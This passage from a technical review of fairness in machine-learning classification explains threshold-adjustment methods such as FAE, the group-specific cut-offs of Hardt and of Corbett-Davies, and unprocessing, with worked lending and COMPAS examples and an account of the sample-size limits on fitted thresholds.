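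FAE first rebalances the training data. It divides the cases into four subgroups by group and outcome and assumes that the protected group's positive cases are the scarcest. Each training set, or "bag", contains all of those cases plus an equal number from each of the other three subgroups. To keep these samples representative, FAE clusters each subgroup and draws from every cluster. It trains an AdaBoost classifier on each bag and combines the classifiers by voting. It uses enough bags that cases left out of one are likely to appear in another.

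Then comes the shift. If the true positive rates still differ by more than a tolerance, FAE works out how many more true positives the disadvantaged group $s$ needs in order to match the other group $\bar{s}$:

$$\mathit{top}_k = \lceil N_s \cdot TPR_{\bar{s}} - A_s \rceil$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of people in group $s$ with positive outcomes, $A_s$ is the number of them the classifier accepted, and $TPR_{\bar{s}}$ is the other group's true positive rate. FAE rounds the result up to a whole number, ranks the wrongly rejected people in group $s$ from highest score to lowest, and sets the group's new threshold to the score of the person in position $\mathit{top}_k$.

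For the protected group in the fictional lending example, the formula gives $230 \times 500/600 - 140 = 51.7$, so the lender needs to accept 52 more repayers. Sixty of the wrongly rejected repayers score 0.4, so the threshold drops to 0.4. The lender must then also accept the 90 defaulters with the same score. The formula leaves them out because it counts only people with positive outcomes. FAE makes up for this later, when it chooses how many bags to keep by minimizing the balanced error plus twice the remaining gap.

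Unlike SDB, FAE can move the boundary for either group, depending on which one the classifier disadvantages. (The published pseudocode assigns the new threshold to the wrong group. The accompanying text has it the right way round.)

Iosifidis and colleagues compared FAE with a version of SDB that they retuned for equal opportunity. They used a cleaned version of the Census data and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. In the bank data, the task is to predict who will open a deposit account, and the protected group is married people. They averaged the results over 10 random splits. A positive gap means that the protected group has the lower true positive rate.

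| Method | Census: balanced accuracy | Census: gap | Bank: balanced accuracy | Bank: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 76.6% | 11.9 points | 66.3% | −6.3 points |
| SDB, retuned | 77.0% | −2.7 points | 66.2% | −5.9 points |
| FAE's shift without rebalancing | 76.9% | −3.0 points | 73.3% | 30.6 points |
| FAE's rebalancing without the shift | 80.9% | −4.3 points | 83.1% | 2.2 points |
| FAE | 81.1% | 1.5 points | 83.3% | −0.1 points |

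On the Census data, moving the boundary alone removed most of the gap. It also raised balanced accuracy slightly, because AdaBoost had predicted high incomes too rarely. Almost all of FAE's further gain in accuracy came from rebalancing.

The bank data show the risk of relying on the shift alone. The gap there favoured married people, the group labelled as protected. SDB can only raise that group's acceptances, which probably explains why it changed so little. FAE's shift can go in either direction, but when applied to an ordinary AdaBoost classifier, it turned a 6-point gap into a 31-point gap in the opposite direction. Iosifidis and colleagues don't explain the overshoot. The shift was set on the training data, where it should have closed the gap, so the overshoot appeared only on new cases.

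## Setting a threshold for every group, and when that is optimal

SDB and FAE move the threshold for only one group, so that threshold has to close the whole gap between the groups, and each further step loses more accuracy than the last. If the lender lowers the threshold for one group and raises it for the other, neither has to move as far. A short calculation gives the pair of thresholds that reaches parity with the least loss of accuracy.

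### Deriving the cut-offs

Let $p$ be an applicant's estimated chance of repaying and $d$ the decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Like Corbett-Davies and colleagues, count a gain of 1 for each positive outcome among the people selected and a cost of $c$ for each selection. A loan then adds $p-c$ on average, and a lender with no fairness requirement should accept everyone with $p \ge c$. Let $\pi_1$ be the protected group's share of all applicants and $\pi_0$ the share of everyone else. The average gain per applicant is

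$$U = \pi_1 E[d(p-c) \mid G=1] + \pi_0 E[d(p-c) \mid G=0].$$

Statistical parity requires $E[d \mid G=1] = E[d \mid G=0]$. The standard way to maximize a quantity under such a requirement is to attach a price to it, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$, and then maximize

$$U + \lambda\,(E[d \mid G=1] - E[d \mid G=0])$$

with no further restriction. In this sum, a loan to a member of the protected group counts in proportion to $\pi_1(p-c)+\lambda$, and a loan to anyone else in proportion to $\pi_0(p-c)-\lambda$. The lender should make the loans for which these amounts are positive, so the cut-offs are

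$$p \ge c - \frac{\lambda}{\pi_1} \;\text{ (protected group)}, \qquad p \ge c + \frac{\lambda}{\pi_0} \;\text{ (everyone else)}.$$

The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because one extra loan changes its acceptance rate by more.

Under equal opportunity, a loan affects the constraint only if the applicant would have repaid, so it counts in proportion to $p$. If $b_g$ is the base rate in group $g$, the true positive rate is $E[dp \mid G=g]/b_g$, and the same steps give

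$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+\lambda/(\pi_1 b_1)} \;\text{ (protected group)}, \qquad p \ge \frac{c}{1-\lambda/(\pi_0 b_0)} \;\text{ (everyone else)}.$$

Parity therefore adds to or subtracts from the cut-off, while equal opportunity multiplies it.

In a numerical example, 500 protected applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and 1,000 other applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. The scores are accurate and $c=0.5$. A single cut-off at 0.5 accepts 37.5% of the protected group and 62.5% of the others. Parity requires cut-offs 0.2 apart, so $\lambda/\pi_1 + \lambda/\pi_0 = 4.5\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda \approx 0.044$. The cut-offs are then 0.367 for the protected group and 0.567 for the others. For equal opportunity, the base rates are 40% for the protected group and 60% for the others, and both true positive rates are about 74% when $\lambda \approx 0.03$. The protected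 group's cut-off is then $0.5/1.22 \approx 0.41$ and the others' is $0.5/0.93 \approx 0.54$.

| Rule | Cut-off, others | Cut-off, protected | Accepted, others | Accepted, protected | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Parity, moving one group (SDB) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25 |
| Parity, equal shifts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 19 |
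| Parity, cheapest shifts | 0.57 | 0.37 | 54% | 54% | 17 |
| Equal opportunity, cheapest shifts | 0.54 | 0.41 | 58% | 49% | 7 |

The parity rule that adds the fewest errors adds a third fewer than SDB. In this case it also leaves the total number of loans unchanged, with about 83 more in one group and 83 fewer in the other, whereas SDB adds 125 loans. However, it denies some applicants outside the protected group loans they would otherwise have received.

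The "equal shifts" row shows reject-option classification, a method by Kamiran and colleagues that relabels only the people in an uncertain band around the decision boundary. It is named after classifiers that decline to decide doubtful cases. Because the band extends equally far on both sides of 0.5, the method is equivalent to using two thresholds, $0.5-\eta$ and $0.5+\eta$, one for each group. These thresholds are optimal for parity only when the two groups are the same size. Here the protected group is half as large as the other, so a symmetric band takes too many loans from the larger group.

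In this example, the number of extra errors rises with the square of the gap closed. Closing half of the 25-point gap adds about 4 errors, a quarter of what closing all of it adds, and closing the last point adds about 1.3. This is why, in many of Fish and colleagues' plots, bias fell a long way before error began to rise.

### Equal opportunity on the ROC curve

Hardt and colleagues describe the same problem using each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. A strict threshold sits near the bottom left corner, where almost nobody gets a loan, and a lenient one sits near the top right. A more informative score bends the curve further towards the top left.

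Equal opportunity requires points at the same height, or true positive rate, on both ROC curves. If the scores are continuous, each curve passes through every height between 0 and 1, so one fixed threshold per group is enough, and the lender only has to choose the height. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss is a convex function of the true positive rate. It therefore has a single valley, and a search that repeatedly discards a third of the range finds the best rate.

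Equalized odds requires the same point on both curves, which is possible only where the curves meet. They always meet at the two corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody, but may not meet anywhere else. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing. If a lender randomly assigns some applicants to one threshold and the rest to another, the rates lie on the straight line between the two points. This lets each group reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, and the lender picks the best point that both groups can reach. The lender then approves everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides the cases in between by lottery.

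In the earlier fictional example with four possible scores, none of the useful thresholds gives both groups the same true and false positive rates. If the lender decides some cases by lottery, both groups can have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 46.7%, the shared pair of rates that produces the fewest errors. Among the other applicants, the lender accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and eight in nine of those who score 0.6. In the protected group, it accepts everyone who scores at least 0.6 and 110 of the 150 people who score 0.4. This produces about 29 more errors than a single threshold, and the lottery denies loans to 33 people with a 60% chance of repaying.

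Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same features can satisfy equalized odds only if the data meet conditions they call "rather restrictive", whereas a randomized one can do so under mild assumptions. They also warn that people could misuse a randomized system in ways that make its decisions deterministic again, and so generally unfair. For instance, if a lender let rejected applicants reapply until they won the draw, everyone in the lottery band would eventually get a loan.

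### What each criterion cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to the 301,536 credit scores from 2003, grouping people as Asian, White, Hispanic or Black. They counted a person as a defaulter if that person failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The table gives each rule's profit as a share of the maximum. The maximum comes from setting each group's cut-off at the lender's break-even point, the score at which 82% of that group don't default.

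| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, no fairness requirement | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity reduces the lender's profit by 7.2% and statistical parity reduces it by 30.2%. Equalized odds reduces profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts default less well for some groups than for others. The lender must treat every group's scores as if they were as uninformative as those of the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. Lending also becomes more conservative, so non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. Under statistical parity, Black non-defaulters, who were the least likely to qualify, gain an advantage.

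Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. Under the profit-maximizing rule, a lender has little reason to do so for a small group, and some creditworthy members of that group are denied loans. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, and it can limit this loss by collecting better data.

A score with an 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan, so the percentages aren't forecasts for a real lender. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it shows the difference between the criteria more clearly.

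### Why other rules do no better

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can't do better than the best thresholds by using a more complicated rule that goes back to the applicants' features. Their proof assumes that the score is each person's true probability of repaying, given all the features and the group.

The proof starts with any rule that satisfies the chosen criterion and builds a new one from it. The new rule replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person from the same group who has the same true probability of repayment, then applies the original rule. People with the same probability repay at the same rate, whatever their other features, so the swap doesn't change acceptance rates, error rates or average loss. The new rule depends only on the group and the probability of repayment.

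In practice scores are estimates, and a second theorem bounds the extra loss this causes. Let $d_K$ be the largest difference, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the share of people above the threshold under the estimated score and under the true one. The best equalized-odds rule built from the estimated score then has an expected loss at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d_K$ higher than that of the best possible equalized-odds rule. If $d_K$ is 5 percentage points, the bound is 0.14, on a scale where one wrong decision has a loss of at most 1. That is large for a lender whose total error rate might be 0.15.

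Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal when a rule must satisfy statistical parity or predictive equality. In their setting, a judge decides whether to detain a defendant until trial, $p$ is the chance that the defendant commits a violent crime if released, and $c$ is the cost of detaining one person. For statistical parity, the proof is that whatever share of each group a rule detains, detaining the riskiest people in that group prevents the most crime.

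The proof for predictive equality shows that any rule that isn't a threshold can be improved by changing who is detained within a group. Suppose a rule detains someone with a 10% risk and releases people from the same group with a 40% risk. On average, releasing the low-risk person removes 0.9 false positives and detaining a high-risk person adds 0.6, so the judge can detain 1.5 high-risk people for each low-risk person released without changing the false positive rate. This prevents 0.6 crimes on average instead of 0.1. The result also holds when the false positive rates only have to be within some tolerance of each other, and when the number of detainees is fixed. It assumes that risk varies continuously, with no clusters of people at exactly the same value.

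The same theorem shows that with no fairness requirement the best rule is a single threshold for everyone. Requiring fairness by any of these measures therefore reduces the benefit being maximized, unless the group thresholds happen to coincide. The conflict can remain even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but different spreads, and the group with more people at the high-risk end had higher detention and false positive rates under a common threshold.

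### The estimates from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the size of the loss using records of 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. Their own risk model, trained without race as an input, predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They required each rule to detain 30% of defendants and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

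| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of a higher-risk defendant, who is released. The single threshold has the drawback of detaining Black defendants at a higher rate, 40% compared with 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%.

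The calculation treats every violent crime as equally serious and every detention as equally costly, and it counts only immediate effects. It measures violent crime by new arrests within two years. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the model overstates that group's risk, and the estimated cost of fairness is too high.

Hardt and colleagues describe another limit, which applies to any method based only on scores, groups and outcomes. They construct two situations with identical statistics. In the first, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with one that merely reveals the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, the score is based on income, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. The same adjustment of thresholds therefore satisfies equalized odds in both, but it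 removes profiling in the first and introduces a preference for one group in the second. A lender can tell which situation it is in only by knowing where the features come from.

### Ranking people by what each change buys

The Lagrangian cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group. In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) replace the group with an estimate. Their method gives each person a bias score, which is the effect that reversing the decision about that person would have on the gap, divided by the classifier's confidence in the decision. For statistical parity, the effect depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, and the confidence is $|2p-1|$. The method reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores until the gap is small enough.

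Suppose a third of applicants belong to the protected group. Reversing the rejection of a known member adds 3 units (one divided by the group's share), so at $p=0.4$, where confidence is 0.2, the bias score is $3/0.2=15$. A known member at $p=0.2$ scores 5. An accepted applicant from outside the group at $p=0.6$ scores 7.5, and so would lose the loan before the known member at $p=0.2$ gained one. A rejected applicant at $p=0.4$ who is equally likely to belong to either group scores 3.75. Chen and colleagues prove that changing decisions in this order loses the least accuracy. When the groups are known, the method reduces to the cut-offs derived above. For equalized odds, each person has two bias scores, and the rule uses a weighted sum of them.

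The method depends on good estimates of both the outcome and the group. Chen and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, by predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. It reduced the larger of the two error-rate gaps between men and women from 23.8 to 4.0 points, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.3%. The method of Hardt and colleagues left a similar gap, but its accuracy was 71.7%. On the COMPAS data, which contain only 5,278 people, the gaps on new cases were well above the limits Chen and colleagues had set.

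### When the best threshold is an upper limit

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the optimality result to partial fairness and to a much wider family of fairness measures. The Pareto frontier is the set of rules where neither the decision-maker's gain nor the fairness measure can be improved without worsening the other. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for any measure based on the average benefit to each group's members, every rule on this frontier uses a fixed threshold for each group, with no lotteries. The proof doesn't cover equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once.

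Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so the people with the lowest probabilities get the positive decision and those with the highest don't. This can happen when the decision helps some people and harms others, but not under statistical parity, where every positive decision counts as an equal benefit. In one example, which fits a treatment with severe side effects, a sick patient gains 1 from treatment and a healthy one loses 1. The decision-maker gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one. Fairness here means the average benefit is the same in both groups.

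Suppose one group benefits more, and the clinic wants to lower that group's average benefit with the smallest loss to itself. The clinic loses 0.05 by treating someone with a 30% chance of being sick, which reduces the group's benefit by 0.4. Once it has treated everyone in the group, it can lower the benefit further only by refusing patients. Refusing a patient with a 60% chance of being sick loses the clinic 0.4 and reduces the benefit by 0.2, a loss of 2 per unit of benefit removed. The loss is only 1 per unit for a patient who is certainly sick, so the clinic does best by turning away the sickest patients. In Wilms and Heitz's simulation, the frontier took this form for every gap below 0.18. A rule can therefore be Pareto-optimal and still indefensible if the fairness measure improves when the better-off group is harmed.

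Wilms and Heitz also found that group thresholds can appear without anyone choosing them. Using the Census income data, they examined a method that builds fairness into training and does not use sex as a feature. They plotted the share of people accepted in each range of estimated probability and found a blurred threshold for each sex. The two thresholds moved in opposite directions as the fairness requirement tightened. Other features contained enough information about sex for the trained classifier to approximate the optimal rule.

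### Equal reliability needs a different kind of rule

A lender might want the equal reliability that Northpointe claimed for COMPAS, so that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in each group and rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this once a threshold is applied, because the threshold treats everyone on the same side of it alike, and the groups can have different mixtures of scores on each side. In the four-score example, the scores are calibrated in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, 71.4% of accepted applicants outside the protected group repay, compared with 70% inside it. Among rejected applicants, 33.3% of those outside the protected group would have repaid, compared with 30% inside it.

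Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, showed that upper limits can be optimal here too. If 90% of a group would repay, any rule that accepts the group's best applicants has a repayment rate of at least 90%. If the accepted members of the other group repay at only 80%, the lender can match the rates by leaving out the first group's best applicants. Requiring groups to have equal repayment rates among accepted people and also among rejected people leads to more complex rules, which in all but one group accept some people ahead of others who are more likely to repay.

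Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact method for the more realistic case where scores take a limited number of values. For each group, they map every pair of repayment rates, one among accepted applicants and one among rejected applicants, that a decision rule could produce. They then search the edge of the region that all the groups share. If a point lies inside a group's own region, the rule for that group combines a threshold with a lottery that ignores the score.

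On the credit scores, under the unconstrained rule, the repayment rate among accepted people was 91% for the White group and 79% for the Black group. Among rejected people, the rates were 20% and 13%. Under Benger and Ligett's rule, the rates in both groups were 91% among accepted people and 23% among rejected people, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. The rule needed the score-blind lottery for the White group. With many groups, the method can fail to find a useful rule, because there may be no pair of rates that all of them can reach.

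### Where correcting a finished model falls short

The optimality proofs assume that the score contains everything the features reveal about the outcome. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that without such a score, correcting a trained predictor to satisfy equalized odds can be "highly suboptimal".

Suppose two groups of loan applicants are the same size, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other repay. One other feature, which is either positive or negative, matches the true outcome 85% of the time in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores this feature, because even an applicant with a negative reading has a 61% chance of repaying if they belong to the first group. It accepts all of the first group and none of the second, and is right 90% of the time. Adjusting its decisions afterward can't distinguish between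 people in the same group, because they all received the same decision. The only way to make the adjusted decisions satisfy equalized odds is to accept everyone with the same probability, which is right half the time. A classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds and be right 85% of the time.

The probabilities behind the decisions would have been enough to recover the 85% rule. They are 0.98 and 0.61 in the first group and 0.39 and 0.02 in the second, so cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would work. Tang and Zhang prove that correcting yes-or-no decisions can never beat training with the fairness requirement built in, and that this doesn't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which is about true probabilities. A lender who buys only decisions from an outside company therefore has much less room to correct for unfairness than one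 who buys scores, and a lender whose scores are poor estimates is somewhere in between.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of the learning process. They describe a nearly optimal way to do this with limited data, but argue that it would take an impractical amount of computation, so they propose a looser definition of equalized odds that makes the problem tractable.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to keep the convenience of adjustable thresholds while losing less accuracy. They start from the thresholds that achieve exact parity. As the lender allows a larger gap, the thresholds move back towards 0.5. The first decisions to revert are those with scores nearest the exact-parity thresholds, which are also the ones that reduce accuracy most. If many people's scores lie near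 those thresholds, allowing a slightly larger gap recovers a lot of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a model to concentrate scores there while still predicting well, then adjust the thresholds as usual.

They compared methods on four datasets by the area each one's trade-off curve covers, where larger is better. On CelebA, their method scored 0.82, against 0.73 for ordinary threshold adjustment. On the Census data the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A method that trains a separate model for each level of fairness did better on two of the four datasets. Their theorem concerns how quickly accuracy returns as the fairness requirement loosens, so it doesn't show that their method loses less accuracy at exact parity. The method also requires access to the training process, which a lender that buys its scores from another company doesn't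 have.

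## What threshold adjustment achieves on real data, and where it fails

In theory, adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model loses little accuracy when its scores are close to true probabilities, and can lose a lot when they are not. Hundreds of papers since 2016 have offered improvements on the threshold method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested a sample of those methods by training about 11,000 models, and none of them beat well-chosen thresholds on the most accurate model. (Moritz Hardt is an author of both the original method and the test.)

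### Unprocessing

Earlier comparisons of threshold adjustment with other fairness methods had two faults. Most training-time methods only narrow the gap in error rates, while researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the gap was exactly zero, which lowers accuracy more. The methods also started from different models, so a new method could look better just because its underlying scores were better. Cruz and Hardt address the second fault with a step they call unprocessing, which removes the fairness correction from a model so that models can be compared on equal terms.

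In an invented example, ordinary model A is 82% accurate with a 30-point gap between groups, and model B, trained to be fair, is 79% accurate with an 8-point gap. Neither is better on both measures.

1. Keep B's scores but discard its decisions. Choose a new threshold for each group that minimizes errors, with no fairness requirement. B's accuracy rises to, say, 80.5% and its gap to 28 points.
2. Do the same to A, which changes little because A had no fairness correction. A is still about 82% accurate, so A has the better scores.
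3. Choose thresholds on A's scores that minimize errors while keeping the gap to 8 points, and compare the result with the original B.

If accurate scores are what matters, A should now be at least as accurate as B with the same gap.

Cruz and Hardt tested this on six datasets. Five come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth covers medical spending. For each evaluation they trained 1,000 models: 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 random settings. They unprocessed all 1,000, kept the most accurate model, and set thresholds on it for every permitted gap in steps of one point. They measured the gap by equalized odds, using the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps. On new cases, the adjusted model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every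 size of gap, within statistical error.

When some gap between groups is permitted, Cruz and Hardt choose thresholds with a linear programme, a standard kind of optimization problem that software solves in seconds. Each group is assigned a point on or under its ROC curve, and the points must lie within the permitted distance of one another. Permitting a gap can also remove the need to decide some people's outcomes at random. In one of their examples, exact equality required random decisions, but a permitted gap of 5 points did not.

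On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, because that method happened to produce better scores. But thresholds could supply the fairness afterwards. Some fairness methods were also much slower to train, and one popular approach took about ten times as long as the model it was built on. Combining fairness training with output adjustment doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models trained with a fairness penalty and then adjusted usually gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

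Cruz and Hardt tested only five fairness methods, since few others had usable code, and looked only at error rates, so their result doesn't directly cover statistical parity. Their results on the medical data, which covers 49,075 people, had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt also warn that a small dataset may yield scores too far from the true probabilities for adjusting thresholds to be the best correction. All six datasets are tables of facts about people, and standard algorithms already predict about as well as any method can on this kind of data.

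### Images and text

Scores from images and text are more likely to fall short of the best possible prediction. That may be why Sakata and Fukuchi's reshaped scores helped on celebrity photographs but hardly at all on Census data.

Medical imaging may be a more favourable case for threshold adjustment. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 133 classifiers across patient groups and separated two possible causes of unequal errors. A model may be worse at ranking one group's images, so that sick patients don't reliably score above healthy ones, and no threshold can fix that. Or it may rank both groups equally well but give one group higher scores overall, so a shared threshold produces more false alarms in that group.

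For chest X-rays, the second cause fits race differences better. The researchers had race data for two hospitals, and at neither did any of 117 models show a statistically significant race difference in ranking. The false positive rate, however, differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the typical model, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The result held for another 299 models, including some built on an image-processing network with random, untrained weights.

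Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check thresholds before retraining a model, but they didn't test any correction. Raising the threshold for the group with more false alarms would also make the model miss more disease in that group. Their tests could have missed modest differences in ranking, since at the first hospital a gap had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking did differ significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and adjusting thresholds alone can't fix those differences.

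For text, which method works better depends on how the classifier produces its scores. Atwood and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, found that fairness training gave the better trade-off when they could train a classifier on a language model's internal representation of the text. When they could only prompt the model for a decision, adjusting its outputs was promising, and asking it to be fair had little effect.

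Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used models that can be reached only through prompts, such as GPT-4o. They asked the model to predict both the outcome and the person's group, then recalibrated the probabilities of its answers on labelled cases. On the Census income task, this gives four numbers per person. With fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, recalibrating these worked better than training a fair classifier on the 97 original features or on thousands of internal features, which overfitted. With more examples, the four-number version stopped improving and the others overtook it, because it was limited by the information in the scores, as the theory predicts. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and results generally improved with more capable ones.

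Changing a threshold that is the same for all groups has no predictable effect on parity. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) examines commercial services that flag harmful text. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved parity for Perspective and worsened it for Google Cloud's moderation service.

### Eight evaluations of one tool

Cruz and Hardt had large datasets and chose their thresholds on data the models had not seen. Many organizations will have neither advantage. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, an off-the-shelf tool from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that finds thresholds for each group and, where necessary, chooses randomly between two of them. Narla ran eight evaluations on seven data sources (one set of law school records appears twice), covering criminal justice, income, loans, health care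 and education. Each evaluation measured the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

The gap started above 20 points in 14 combinations of dataset and model, and the tool narrowed it in 9 of them. It worked best on the law school data, where the gap for one model fell from 35 points to 3. The gap started below 5 points in four combinations, and the tool widened it in three of them. One of these increases was only a tenth of a point. The other two were on the farm loan data, where the gap between types of business rose from 0.5 to 1.6 points with one model and from 0.9 to 3.1 with the other.

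Threshold adjustment failed on five of the 14 large gaps, but all five failures disappeared when Narla checked how the gaps had been measured and the thresholds fitted. The table shows these failures and a sixth, from medical survey data, where the initial gap was moderate.

| Data and model | Gap, as first measured | Gap, after the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | leave out tiny groups |
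| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 | leave out tiny groups |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 | leave out tiny groups |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | leave out tiny groups |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | fit thresholds on held-out data |
| Medical survey, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.086 → 0.037 | fit thresholds on held-out data |

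The first check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group of one can only have a positive prediction rate of 0 or 100%, and changing one decision in a group of seven moves its rate by 14 percentage points. The 0.714 that appears twice in the table is five sevenths, so it probably reflects those eight people. Without them, the tool narrowed the gap for all three COMPAS models. Leaving out tiny groups makes the measurement more reliable, but the check then doesn't cover how the tool treats the people in them.

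The second check concerns the records used to choose the thresholds. Narla had first used the records that trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. A random forest can nearly memorize its training records. On the student data it classified all of them correctly, so records with a positive outcome must have had high scores and the rest low ones. New students are harder to predict, and their scores spread across the middle. Thresholds that equalize the groups on the training records can therefore give very different acceptance rates on new ones.

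When Narla set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the gap for the student random forest fell to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. For the other two types of model, which memorize less, holding out data made the improvements smaller, perhaps because less was left for training. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on fairness methods, describes a toolkit called OxonFair that can choose each group's threshold on validation data not used in training.

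Luck probably also helped make the gap as small as 0.007. The student data has 395 records. If a fifth of them formed the test set, as in the COMPAS evaluation, it had about 40 girls and 40 boys, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.11 even with perfect thresholds. A gap of 0.363 is too large to be chance, but with so few students, 0.007 can't be distinguished from 0.1.

Narla also got different results from identical runs, because the tool's lottery drew new random numbers each time. Fixing the random seed solved this. Without a fixed seed, an organization could approve an applicant one day and reject the same applicant the next.

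### How far a fitted threshold can miss

Both of Narla's checks depend on sample size. Suppose a lender wants to accept half of each group and has records of 30 people from one group and 3,000 from the other. It sets each group's threshold so that exactly half of the recorded scores are above it. But the 30 people are a random sample, and another 30 would have had a different middle score, so the share of that group's future applicants above the threshold won't be exactly half.

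For a share near one half, the standard error from $n$ cases is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors, which gives

$$\text{likely miss} \approx 2 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The lender's true acceptance rate could be between about 32% and 68% for the smaller group, which has 30 records, and between about 48% and 52% for the larger group, which has 3,000. Having 100 times as many records makes the larger group's error only ten times smaller. The true gap between the groups could be 18 points even though the lender saw exact parity in its data, and collecting more records from the larger group would hardly help.

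Equal opportunity needs even more data, because only people with positive outcomes count towards a true positive rate. If 46% of the small group repay, the lender has only about 14 records for estimating that rate, and the likely miss rises to about 27 percentage points.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, turn this into a guarantee. The lender chooses the largest gap it will accept, $\alpha$, and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. The method then calculates a safety margin $\epsilon$ from the size of each group and adjusts the thresholds until the gap in the data is at most $\alpha - \epsilon$. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any underlying model. For statistical parity between two groups with $n_0$ and $n_1$ records, the margin is

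$$\epsilon = \sum_{g=0,1} \left( 72\sqrt{\frac{2\log 4e^2}{n_g}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2 n_g}} \right).$$

The second term covers the sampling error of a threshold fixed in advance, and the first covers the extra risk of trying every possible threshold on the same data and keeping one that happens to look fair. Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest constant. Their value of 72 is far too large for practical use, because for a group of 3,000 the first term alone exceeds 3, although a gap can never exceed 1. For statistical parity with one threshold per group, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality lets the lender drop the first term.

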